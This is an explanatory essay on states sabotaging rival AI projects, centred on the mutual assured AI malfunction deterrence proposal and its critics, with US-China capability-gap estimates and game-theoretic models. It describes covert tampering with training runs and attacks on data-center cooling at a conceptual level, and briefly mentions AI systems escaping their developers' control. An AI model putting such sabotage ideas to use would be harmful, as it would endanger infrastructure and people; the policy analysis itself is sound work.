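# Cyber sabotage of rival AI projects by a state with a lead in AI

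## What a lead in AI is, and what sabotaging a rival's project would mean

Cyber sabotage of a rival AI project means using computer networks, or tampered software or hardware, to damage, degrade or disable the systems another country uses to build its most capable AI. The best-known proposal that relies on such attacks is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out the proposal in March 2025. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

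Suppose that country A's best AI systems are six months ahead of country B's. Analysts call this margin a frontier lead and usually measure it as the time since A's best model performed as well as B's best does now. B has just begun its largest training run, a computation that will use tens of thousands of chips for three months to produce its next model. A's intelligence service has access to the network of the data center that hosts the run. It could wait and copy the finished model. It could introduce small errors so that the model turns out worse than expected and B's engineers suspect they made a mistake. It could shut off the cooling and force the run to stop. Or it could leave the run alone, and in six months B would have systems roughly as good as A's are today.

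Suppose A chooses the small errors and they delay B by two months. A's lead grows from six months to eight, provided A keeps up its own pace and B doesn't make up the lost time. A has to weigh those two months against the chance that B discovers the sabotage.

### What an AI project consists of

The physical core of an AI project is its chips, which do the arithmetic of training far faster than ordinary processors. They sit in racks in a purpose-built data center with its own power supply and cooling. *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a Help Net Security article, reports estimates for two such sites from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. Project Rainier, the Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. The OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene,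 Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. A rack of AI chips consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and above 100 kilowatts it needs liquid cooling, which older data centers would have to be rebuilt to provide. A developer that loses such a site therefore cannot simply move its work to any large data center with free space.

The rest of a project, which is less visible from the air, includes the training data, the software that coordinates the chips, and the staff. The finished product is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Even a very large model's weights fit on a handful of storage drives. Damaging a data center after training has ended does not affect weights that the developer has stored elsewhere or published. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, as 80,000 Hours notes in *China's AI runs on American chips*. After that, an attacker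 can't destroy the model by sabotaging a single copy.

A training run begins with weights that hold no useful information. The chips process a batch of data, and the software computes how far the model's outputs were from the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats a great many times. The chips must constantly exchange results, so a fault in one part can stall the whole computation. Faults are routine when tens of thousands of machines run for months, so the software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, from which an interrupted run can restart.

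The amount of work lost to sabotage depends on how recent the last undamaged checkpoint is. If the software saves a checkpoint every four hours, a crash destroys at most four hours of work and two on average, and the developer also loses the time it takes to repair the equipment. An error that goes unnoticed does more damage, because every checkpoint saved after it began contains it too. Engineers who discover the error after three weeks must go back three weeks, assuming they can tell when it began.

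The picture of one giant training run is also somewhat out of date. Developers pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, then post-train it, refining it on narrower tasks and graded answers. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, relays estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will rise from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. If that is right, a saboteur who ruined one pre-training run would affect a small share of the work, though an important one, because post-training starts from the weights that pre-training produces. The shift also matters because, as Qian points out, American and Chinese developers pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet but use different specialized material for post-training.

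### Four kinds of hostile act

Espionage copies information and leaves the original in working order. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, as The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The method, distillation, trains one model on the answers of another and does not require the original model's weights. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If the accusation is true, the American developers have lost some of their lead, but their models still work as before and their equipment is intact.

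Covert sabotage is meant to look like an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe this kind of sabotage when they write of covert operations that degrade training runs. The small errors in country B's run are an example, and they help A only as long as B keeps looking for a bug rather than a saboteur.

A cyberattack is overt if the victim can tell it was attacked, even if it can't tell by whom. If a data center's cooling controls all fail at once and the attacker's software is still on the machines, the owner knows the failure was deliberate. Identifying the attacker, known as attribution, may take months or never succeed.

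Kinetic attack is physical destruction, for example by missile or drone. Help Net Security reports that on March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates, but no strike on it followed. The episode showed that cheap drones can reach expensive AI buildings. It is poor evidence about sabotage between AI rivals, since Iran has no frontier AI program to protect and the damaged sites served ordinary cloud customers in the region.

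There appears to be no public case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier training run, by cyber or other means. This is fairly good evidence that no overt or kinetic attack has happened, because a large developer could hardly hide a ruined data center. It is weak evidence against covert sabotage, because a successful operation would look like ordinary engineering problems, and a company that uncovered one might have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

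States also hold rivals back by open and legal means, which are not sabotage as the term is used here. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which has left Chinese developers short of computing power, according to *Sharper* (2026), a bulletin from the Center for a New American Security. Selling chips with a hidden defect, by contrast, would be sabotage.

### Two directions

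In the example, the country in front attacks the one behind. The reverse is just as possible: B, afraid of what A will do with its lead, attacks A's next run. Writers on the subject often switch between the two cases, and *Superintelligence Strategy* does so too. In its central scenario, rivals stop the front-runner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if the United States launched a government project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, China would move to prevent it. Yet in both historical precedents they offer for preventive action, the attacker would have been the side that already had the bomb, or its ally, and the target a country still trying to catch up. Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

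A follower that sabotages a leader because it fears domination succeeds if it stops one project, or delays it until the follower can catch up or strike a bargain. A leader that wants to stay ahead has no such stopping point. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies they favored that they thought a bigger lead was always better. She quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". Amodei and the people she met were talking about export controls and measures against distillation, and nothing she reports suggests that they favor sabotage. But a government that had the same aim and was willing to use sabotage would have a reason to attack again each time its rival recovered.

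The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, so wrecking a data center of a given size would remove a much larger share of China's total. Qian regards advanced chips and memory as China's binding constraint, and its plentiful electricity cannot make up for a shortage of them.

The deterrence literature tends to overlook another reason for a follower to hesitate before sabotaging the leader. Trailing developers learn from the leader's published methods, proven shortcuts and models' answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without this help. On that estimate, a follower that halts the leader's work also loses about half a year of its own progress, which it would have to make up by itself. The leader, meanwhile,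 might widen its lead by seven months if it closed those channels, without breaking into a data center. That is over three times what A gained in the example by tampering with a training run. But nobody knows how completely a government could close them, and some of the leaks ChinaTalk lists, such as talk at parties in San Francisco, would be hard to police.

### Denial, punishment, prevention and preemption

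Four terms from military strategy recur in the debate. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, and there are two ways to do it.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it look futile. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to intercept Soviet missiles in flight, attempted this but failed because an impermeable defense proved unachievable. Country B would practice denial if it kept frequent, carefully verified checkpoints in several places and let A know that an attack would set B back only a few hours.

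Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens retaliation for it. Under mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, either superpower could have launched its nuclear missiles, but each knew that the other would answer in kind. B would practice deterrence by punishment if it announced that it would attack A's power grid in response to tampering with B's data centers.

When deterrence fails or nobody tries it, a state may attack first. Strategists classify such attacks by how near the danger was. A preemptive attack hits an enemy that is about to strike. The usual textbook example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed on its border, although historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive attack aims at a threat that may arise later. American officials considered a preventive attack on China's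 nuclear program before China had a bomb.

Sabotage of a training run is nearly always preventive in this sense. An unfinished model cannot attack anyone, and B may only intend to sell software with it. Sabotage would be preemptive only if B already had a working system and was preparing to attack with it, and by then it would be too late to interrupt the training.

### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

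The six months in the example are close to the real figure. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and American models have led it since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, in data through December 2025. More recent figures are similar. Almost two years after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry in January 2025, 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months.

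Some measurements of the US lead over China disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence found on October 5, 2026, that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026). That figure comes from one set of tests, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting a much wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the difference comes from new American releases, and part from recent changes to Artificial Analysis's method that put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

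Neither result translates directly into months. A gap of a few points can mean a long lag on a test that the leading models have nearly mastered, but a very short one on a harder test. The lag between open and closed models can also be confused with the lag between countries. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, had lagged closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on its index. Most of the strongest open models of 2026 have been Chinese, so this suggests that the Chinese lag was shorter than six months for part of the year.

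Government testers have looked mainly at individual models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. On hacking skills, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap for its successor, GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware suggests that the overall gap may reach nine months as the United States tightens controls on chips and distillation, but that projection draws on an Epoch figure that appears to be Barry's, which covers only hacking.

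The best-supported estimate of the lead in general capability in late 2026 is six to seven months, with a plausible range of four to nine. The comparisons behind these figures cover only models that testers could access. A government deciding whether to sabotage a training run would care most about a model that did not yet exist, and about any finished models its rival had not released.

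## Mutual assured AI malfunction: how the threat is meant to deter

MAIM is meant to deter governments from building superintelligence, which does not yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that learned a rival was close to building it would attack the project rather than wait, and that if every government knows this, none will try to build it. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and hostile regimes, and competitiveness, which means not falling behind other countries.

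### The argument

On this view, a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other countries, including those with nuclear weapons, while losing control would endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and that a promise of peaceful use wouldn't reassure Russia.

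Critics doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that China trails by only months, could probably steal the finished weights, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could grow very quickly during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. This part of the premise is a forecast, since nobody has yet observed such a jump. The fear of losing control of AI doesn't depend on a large gap between countries, because a reckless project is equally dangerous to other countries however far behind they are.

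The next premise is that AI projects are easy to sabotage and expensive to protect. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on research.

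If both premises hold, any state considering a bid for superintelligence must expect rivals to wreck the project before it is finished, and so it holds back. The most basic form of this deterrence needs no treaty, only that governments recognize the position they are in. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already in that position.

That makes MAIM both a prediction and a recommendation, which the paper defends together. Delaney considers them separately in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He estimates the odds of the prediction with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.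 Multiplied together, these give the prediction about a 25% chance of being right. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show how an argument can be plausible at each step and still probably wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make an existing danger more predictable, and say they do not advocate attacks.

### The escalation ladder

The threat comes in steps, which the paper arranges as a ladder.

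The lowest rung is espionage, which does no damage but which a government uses to learn which projects to worry about and where they are. The next is covert sabotage, such as the small errors in country B's training run, which the attacker hopes will slow the project without a confrontation. Overt cyberattacks follow, and then kinetic attacks on data centers, which the paper treats as a last resort, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. On the top rung, a state threatens or attacks its rival's assets outside AI.

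An escalation ladder gives the target a chance to back down before the attacker takes harsher measures. It also lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

Covert sabotage fits this scheme badly, because if B's engineers blame a bug, B has received no warning and has no reason to reconsider. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter whether or not the victim can attribute it, because the risk alone is discouraging. That works only for a government that already expects sabotage and plans for it, so the ladder's warnings begin with overt attacks. Covert sabotage may also stop being an option. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-driven progress in surveillance could make it increasingly infeasible,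 and a state that had relied on it would then have to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Left to itself, such a standoff could go wrong in many ways, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several safeguards.

The paper proposes that states tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and its main example of such a threshold is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be precise. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to find out how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point, but the lack of any cyberattack taking down the American grid is weak evidence for it, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

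Developers should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. States should also avoid fortifying them heavily, because a rival could see a fortified data center as preparation for a bid for AI dominance that it would soon be unable to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned similarly when they limited their missile defenses by treaty in 1972.

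Transparency is supposed to protect ordinary AI work, because a state that can inspect a rival's data center and confirm that it only serves consumers has no reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help with inspection, which might let a state check a rival's computing without its officials seeing all of the rival's commercial secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention location verification, a way to confirm where chips are. Joint off-switches would go further by giving more than one state the means to halt a project, so a rival would have less need to break into its systems.

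To keep MAIM working, the United States would have to deliberately leave its most valuable computing exposed to Chinese attack. Delaney argues that supporters of MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers, since it would prevent rivals from seeing what the developers were doing and leave missiles as their best remaining option. But weaker security would also make model weights easier to steal, and a government could hardly choose which foreign intelligence services benefited.

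### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, and in both, each side stays vulnerable to the other. A nuclear power can keep thousands of warheads, and its enemy threatens to respond only if it launches them. Under MAIM, by contrast, rivals threaten to act before the dangerous system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which is a closer parallel than the Cold War. They call the approach preemption, though the usual term is prevention.

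The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why rivals would not wait. It compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes first, because its enemy could strike back. In the race, the model assumes that a leader whose AGI does what it wants dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't credibly threaten to strike back. The expected harm from a disaster then doesn't affect the decision to deploy, because waiting doesn't make disaster any less likely when someone else may go ahead. MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing penalty before the leader finishes.

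Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work:

- the act that would trigger a response was unmistakable;
- each side could see an attack coming;
- each side would know who had launched it;
- enough weapons would survive to strike back;
- those weapons would get through;
- the weapons would not escape their owners' control;
- both sides understood all of this.

They find that MAIM lacks the trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they consider the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja call such comparisons unhelpful. They say MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, because states disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked.

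Their answer addresses attribution and the survival of a retaliatory force, but not what would trigger a response, whether the offense could be detected, or whether the response would work. A threat to prevent something needs all three as much as a threat to retaliate does.

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence in a crisis. He attributes the nuclear peace to neither side being able to gain by striking first. A president who was unsure whether an attack was coming could wait, since enough missiles would survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, a leader who waits may lose the chance to act, because a rival that finishes first may become invulnerable.

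### How large the threat must be

To stop a government's bid for superintelligence, a rival must detect the bid, attack the project, and succeed in stopping it. Nobody has measured the probability of each step, but suppose for illustration that the rival has a 0.6 chance of detecting the bid, a 0.7 chance of attacking if it detects the bid, and a 0.5 chance of stopping the bid if it attacks. The chance that the rival stops the bid is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, so it would fail to stop nearly four bids in five.

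Let V be the value of success to the government, L its loss if the rival stops the bid, and zero the value of holding back. If the chance of being stopped is 0.21, the expected value of the bid is 0.79V − 0.21L, which is negative only if L is more than about 3.8V. In general, if the chance of being stopped is p, the expected value is negative only if L exceeds (1 − p)/p times V. This assumes that every bid the rival fails to stop succeeds, and that the government cares only about expected value.

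| Case | Detection | Attack if detected | Success if attacked | Chance the rival stops the bid | Loss needed, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Detection certain | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| Attack certain | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Success certain | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| All three high | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.4 |

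The attack's chance of success matters most here because it is the lowest of the three factors. Raising any factor by a tenth of its current value has the same effect, but adding ten percentage points helps most when applied to the lowest. That factor also limits how many bids a rival can stop. If half its attacks failed, a rival that detected every bid and always attacked would still stop only half the bids, and the loss would still have to exceed the prize to deter one.

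A low chance of success probably weakens the threat in two ways, because the attack is less likely to work and a government that doubts it will work has less reason to risk it. Wildeford and Delaney similarly warn that a target could deter the sabotage itself, by making it likely to fail or by threatening to retaliate. It is also uncertain how long damage to an AI project would last, and so what "success" could mean.

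The required loss looks even harder to reach if the attack ruins only the project, because the government then loses roughly the money and effort it has already spent. If that is a tenth of the prize, deterrence requires a 91% chance of stopping the bid, and detection, attack and success would each have to be about 97% likely. A threat of near-certain failure could deter without further punishment, but an uncertain one needs a punishment several times larger than the prize. When the prize is dominance over every other country, it is hard to think of a punishment that large except a major war.

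Fear that the rival will win further raises the loss needed to deter a bid. Suppose that holding back leaves a one-in-ten chance that the rival wins the race, and that this would be as bad as winning would be good. With the starting probabilities, the required loss rises from 3.8 to 4.2 times the prize. Mutual restraint could remove that fear, but only if each side believed the other was restrained. Caution could lower the required loss, because a government that hates gambling with its survival might hold back even when a bid looked worthwhile on average. MIRI counts this in MAIM's favor.

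### When sabotage is the best move whatever the other side does

The calculation considers one government's choice, while Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the choices of the United States and China together. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

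Illustrative payoffs, which are not Root's, show how this can happen. If neither country sabotages the other, each gets 3. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. China does better by sabotaging whether the United States refrains (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the United States. Both therefore sabotage and get 1 each, though each could have had 3.

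Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons", destabilizing arms that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, because players in a textbook repeated prisoner's dilemma often cooperate for fear of losing future cooperation. They do so if the weight they put on the next round, relative to the present one, is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. But if a wonder weapon raises the lone saboteur's payoff from 4 to 10, the required weight rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. And if one successful round lets a country dominate the other for good, there is no later round in which to punish it.

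Cooperation becomes possible again once the payoffs include the accumulating dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that don't do what their developers intend. Suppose that any sabotage in the illustrative game worsens these dangers enough to take 2 points from each side. A lone saboteur now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by refraining. Mutual restraint becomes stable, but so does mutual sabotage, since a country that expects an attack still loses less by attacking. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real race is already a trust dilemma of this kind, in which each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do so.

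The two countries' relative positions also matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can either race or pause. A state with a large lead may pause from a position of strength, while a trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Root's first result supports MAIM in one respect, because if the payoffs are right, states have a strong incentive to sabotage each other. But deterrence also requires that a state which holds back be left alone. If sabotage is the best move regardless, rivals will still attack a country that gives up its bid, so it gains nothing by holding back. A prisoner's dilemma assumes that a lone saboteur comes out ahead, but the game can't establish whether that would be true after the victim responds.

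### Coercion or self-defense

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published the first detailed RAND criticism of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in the same month as the proposal. They called the threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". They doubted the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also expected it to make each side suspicious and watch the other for a moment of danger that would be very hard to identify, and they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

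Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the charge mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to preserve a balance of power. They add that norms may change. Nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, but the world came to accept it, and they argue that a world that saw building superintelligence as a grave escalation would likewise accept efforts to stop it.

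The disagreement is partly about words. A threat to wreck a rival's project unless it stops is coercive even when it is justified, as a blockade can be. The reply is therefore an argument that the coercion would be legitimate, and it depends on the target really making a bid for dominance. A government that merely suspected such a bid would also claim self-defense. Whether international law would accept that claim is a separate question. The "unilateral" part of the RAND charge is weaker, since Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to negotiate thresholds and inspections, though they expect the threat to operate even if states don't negotiate.

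Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race itself. Two governments that both fear a rival's superintelligence might attack each other even without a written doctrine. That is probably true, but it leaves open whether announcing thresholds and practicing attacks would make war less likely. Mazarr thinks they would make it more likely, and proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.

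Rehman and colleagues object that the threat gives a government little reason to halt its program. A government that obeys loses the program just as it would in an attack, but by defying the threat it would at least have a chance of winning.

Whether the threat deters a government depends on how much that government must give up to be safe. If the threat covers only an intelligence recursion, a country that avoids one can keep its data centers, its commercial AI and most of its research. It might lose all of these in an attack, so it would give up much less by complying than it would risk by defying the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying threats to especially risky methods, in the hope that rivals choose safer ones. They also argue that the threat would be useful against a government that raced anyway, because that government would have to divert resources from research to defense,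 and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the paper's central one, which was that the threat would keep rivals from racing.

### MIRI's conditions for deterrence

MIRI agrees that states can't be expected to accept a rival's unrestricted AI development, and it has no objection in principle to threats against data centers. Its criticism is that this particular threat would probably not work. Drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, it sets out seven conditions:

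1. Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The side making the threat can tell when someone crosses it.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. It is believably willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits at all.

MIRI argues that a fully automated research effort is a poor red line because a country that has crossed it may be very close to a decisive advantage. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months, which would leave time to react, but MIRI notes that others find a much faster one plausible. Countries can also approach the line gradually, since AI already helps AI researchers and will help them a little more with each model, and no single step would clearly justify an attack. A line around research automation may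 also be impossible to draw narrowly, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. If MIRI is right, a state would have to give up general AI progress to stay safe, so Rehman and colleagues' objection can't be answered by saying that complying would require little sacrifice.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring rival AI projects is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. The state might instead have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, and MIRI can find no precedent for such a demand. *AI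 Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful. In its account, stability depends on both sides having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and states could deliberately increase both.

MIRI expects attacks to delay an AI project rather than end it, since developers track training closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Its evidence includes tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI work, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI reports no exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. MIRI admits that the sample is small, and the exercises reflect what their designers and players believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of how a real data center would fare.

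This matters for the sixth condition, the balance of losses and gains. Strategists generally regard deterrence by denial as more stable than deterrence by punishment, because it threatens only to make an act fail. But if sabotage can only delay a project whose prize is world dominance, denial is too weak, and the threat must also include punishment, such as attacks on things other than AI. MIRI's argument and the illustrative calculation lead to the same difficulty in different ways. A threat limited to the AI project is relatively safe to make but probably too small to deter, and a threat large enough to deter might start the war it was supposed to prevent.

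MIRI's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers large enough for frontier AI. Foreign governments could see a chip factory or a giant data center far more easily than a research method, and they would have years to react. But countries would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, or wait longer for them. They would also have to give up far more to stay on the safe side of the line, which would give them a stronger reason to test whether the threat was real.

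## Who would judge a rival's project dangerous enough to sabotage, and on what evidence

Wherever a state sets its threshold for sabotage, someone has to decide whether a rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "destabilizing AI project" for one that rivals see as a threat to their survival, which leaves the judgment to the rivals. Officials would have to work out, mostly from outside, what another country's developers were doing. Someone with the authority to order an attack would then have to decide whether the evidence justified one.

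### What an outsider could see

Five kinds of evidence come up in the debate: a project's computing power, the measured abilities of its models, signs that AI is doing the research, secrecy, and its developers' stated goals.

Computing power is the easiest evidence to observe. Satellites can photograph a data center under construction, and the size of its power supply and cooling plant indicates roughly how many chips it will hold. But the images can't show whether those chips will train a model or answer customers' questions. In a critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. In his scenario, Washington then starts carrying out its sabotage plans and may provoke retaliation, even though the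 Chinese project posed no threat.

Judging a project by its computing power can also underestimate it. DeepSeek built R1, the model that startled the industry in January 2025, with much less infrastructure than American developers needed for theirs, and credited better algorithms for part of its success. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold therefore wants governments to follow algorithms, model architectures and efficient use of data as closely as hardware, along with talent and energy. Algorithmic advances are harder to spot than a data center, since a new algorithm may exist only on one company's servers until the company publishes it. R1 is a limited example, though, because it brought DeepSeek close to the leaders but not ahead of them.

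Governments can test a rival's finished models directly, and Chinese developers make this easy by publishing most of theirs. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese system that could run a hacking campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system were better at it. He adds that policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

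It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold of this kind. Remler's comparison of hacking skill combines scores from several testers, who ran the models with different software and in some cases used only 35 to 40 tasks. On a 40-task test, one task changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. An absolute threshold would also apply to every country's models. In Remler's data the best American models stay ahead of the best Chinese ones, so the same rule would have given China a reason to attack an American developer before the United States had a reason to attack a Chinese one.

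Official testing has also been slow. By June 2026, according to Remler, the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release. That would help companies decide whether to use a model, but by then anyone could have downloaded it.

Hendrycks and Khoja favor automated AI research as the threshold. Evidence of it is the most closely tied to the danger they fear, but an outsider would have great trouble seeing it, because AI systems doing research could run on the same chips, in the same buildings, as those serving customers. A rival would need a spy or a hacker to get the developer's internal records. MIRI objects to this threshold because AI might do slightly more of the research each month, so even analysts with the records might be left arguing about when the company had crossed it.

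Secrecy is weak evidence that a project is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a hardened project and a refusal to negotiate as proof of hostile intentions, but a company that improved its security to keep thieves out would look much the same from abroad as one preparing a bid for dominance. Their inference is stronger if the rival has also refused repeated offers of inspection, since a company worried only about thieves might accept some form of inspection.

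Developers' own statements are one source of evidence, but they are hard to interpret. As evidence that a recursion is a real plan, Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Some Chinese companies have similar ambitions. Remler reports that DeepSeek's chief executive presents the company as a laboratory dedicated to AGI, and that Moonshot and Zhipu share that vision. But CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI does not yet guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, though it is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. If stated intent were the test, China would have a stronger case for sabotaging American projects than the United States would have for sabotaging Chinese ones.

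Statements can also hide progress. Arnold expects a government that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced. In early 2026 Zhipu's cofounder Tang Jie said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Remler takes this as an admission that chip shortages had done damage, which is the most likely explanation. But an analyst who expected deception would dismiss the remark, so it would do little to reassure the people most inclined to attack.

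### The dispute over observability

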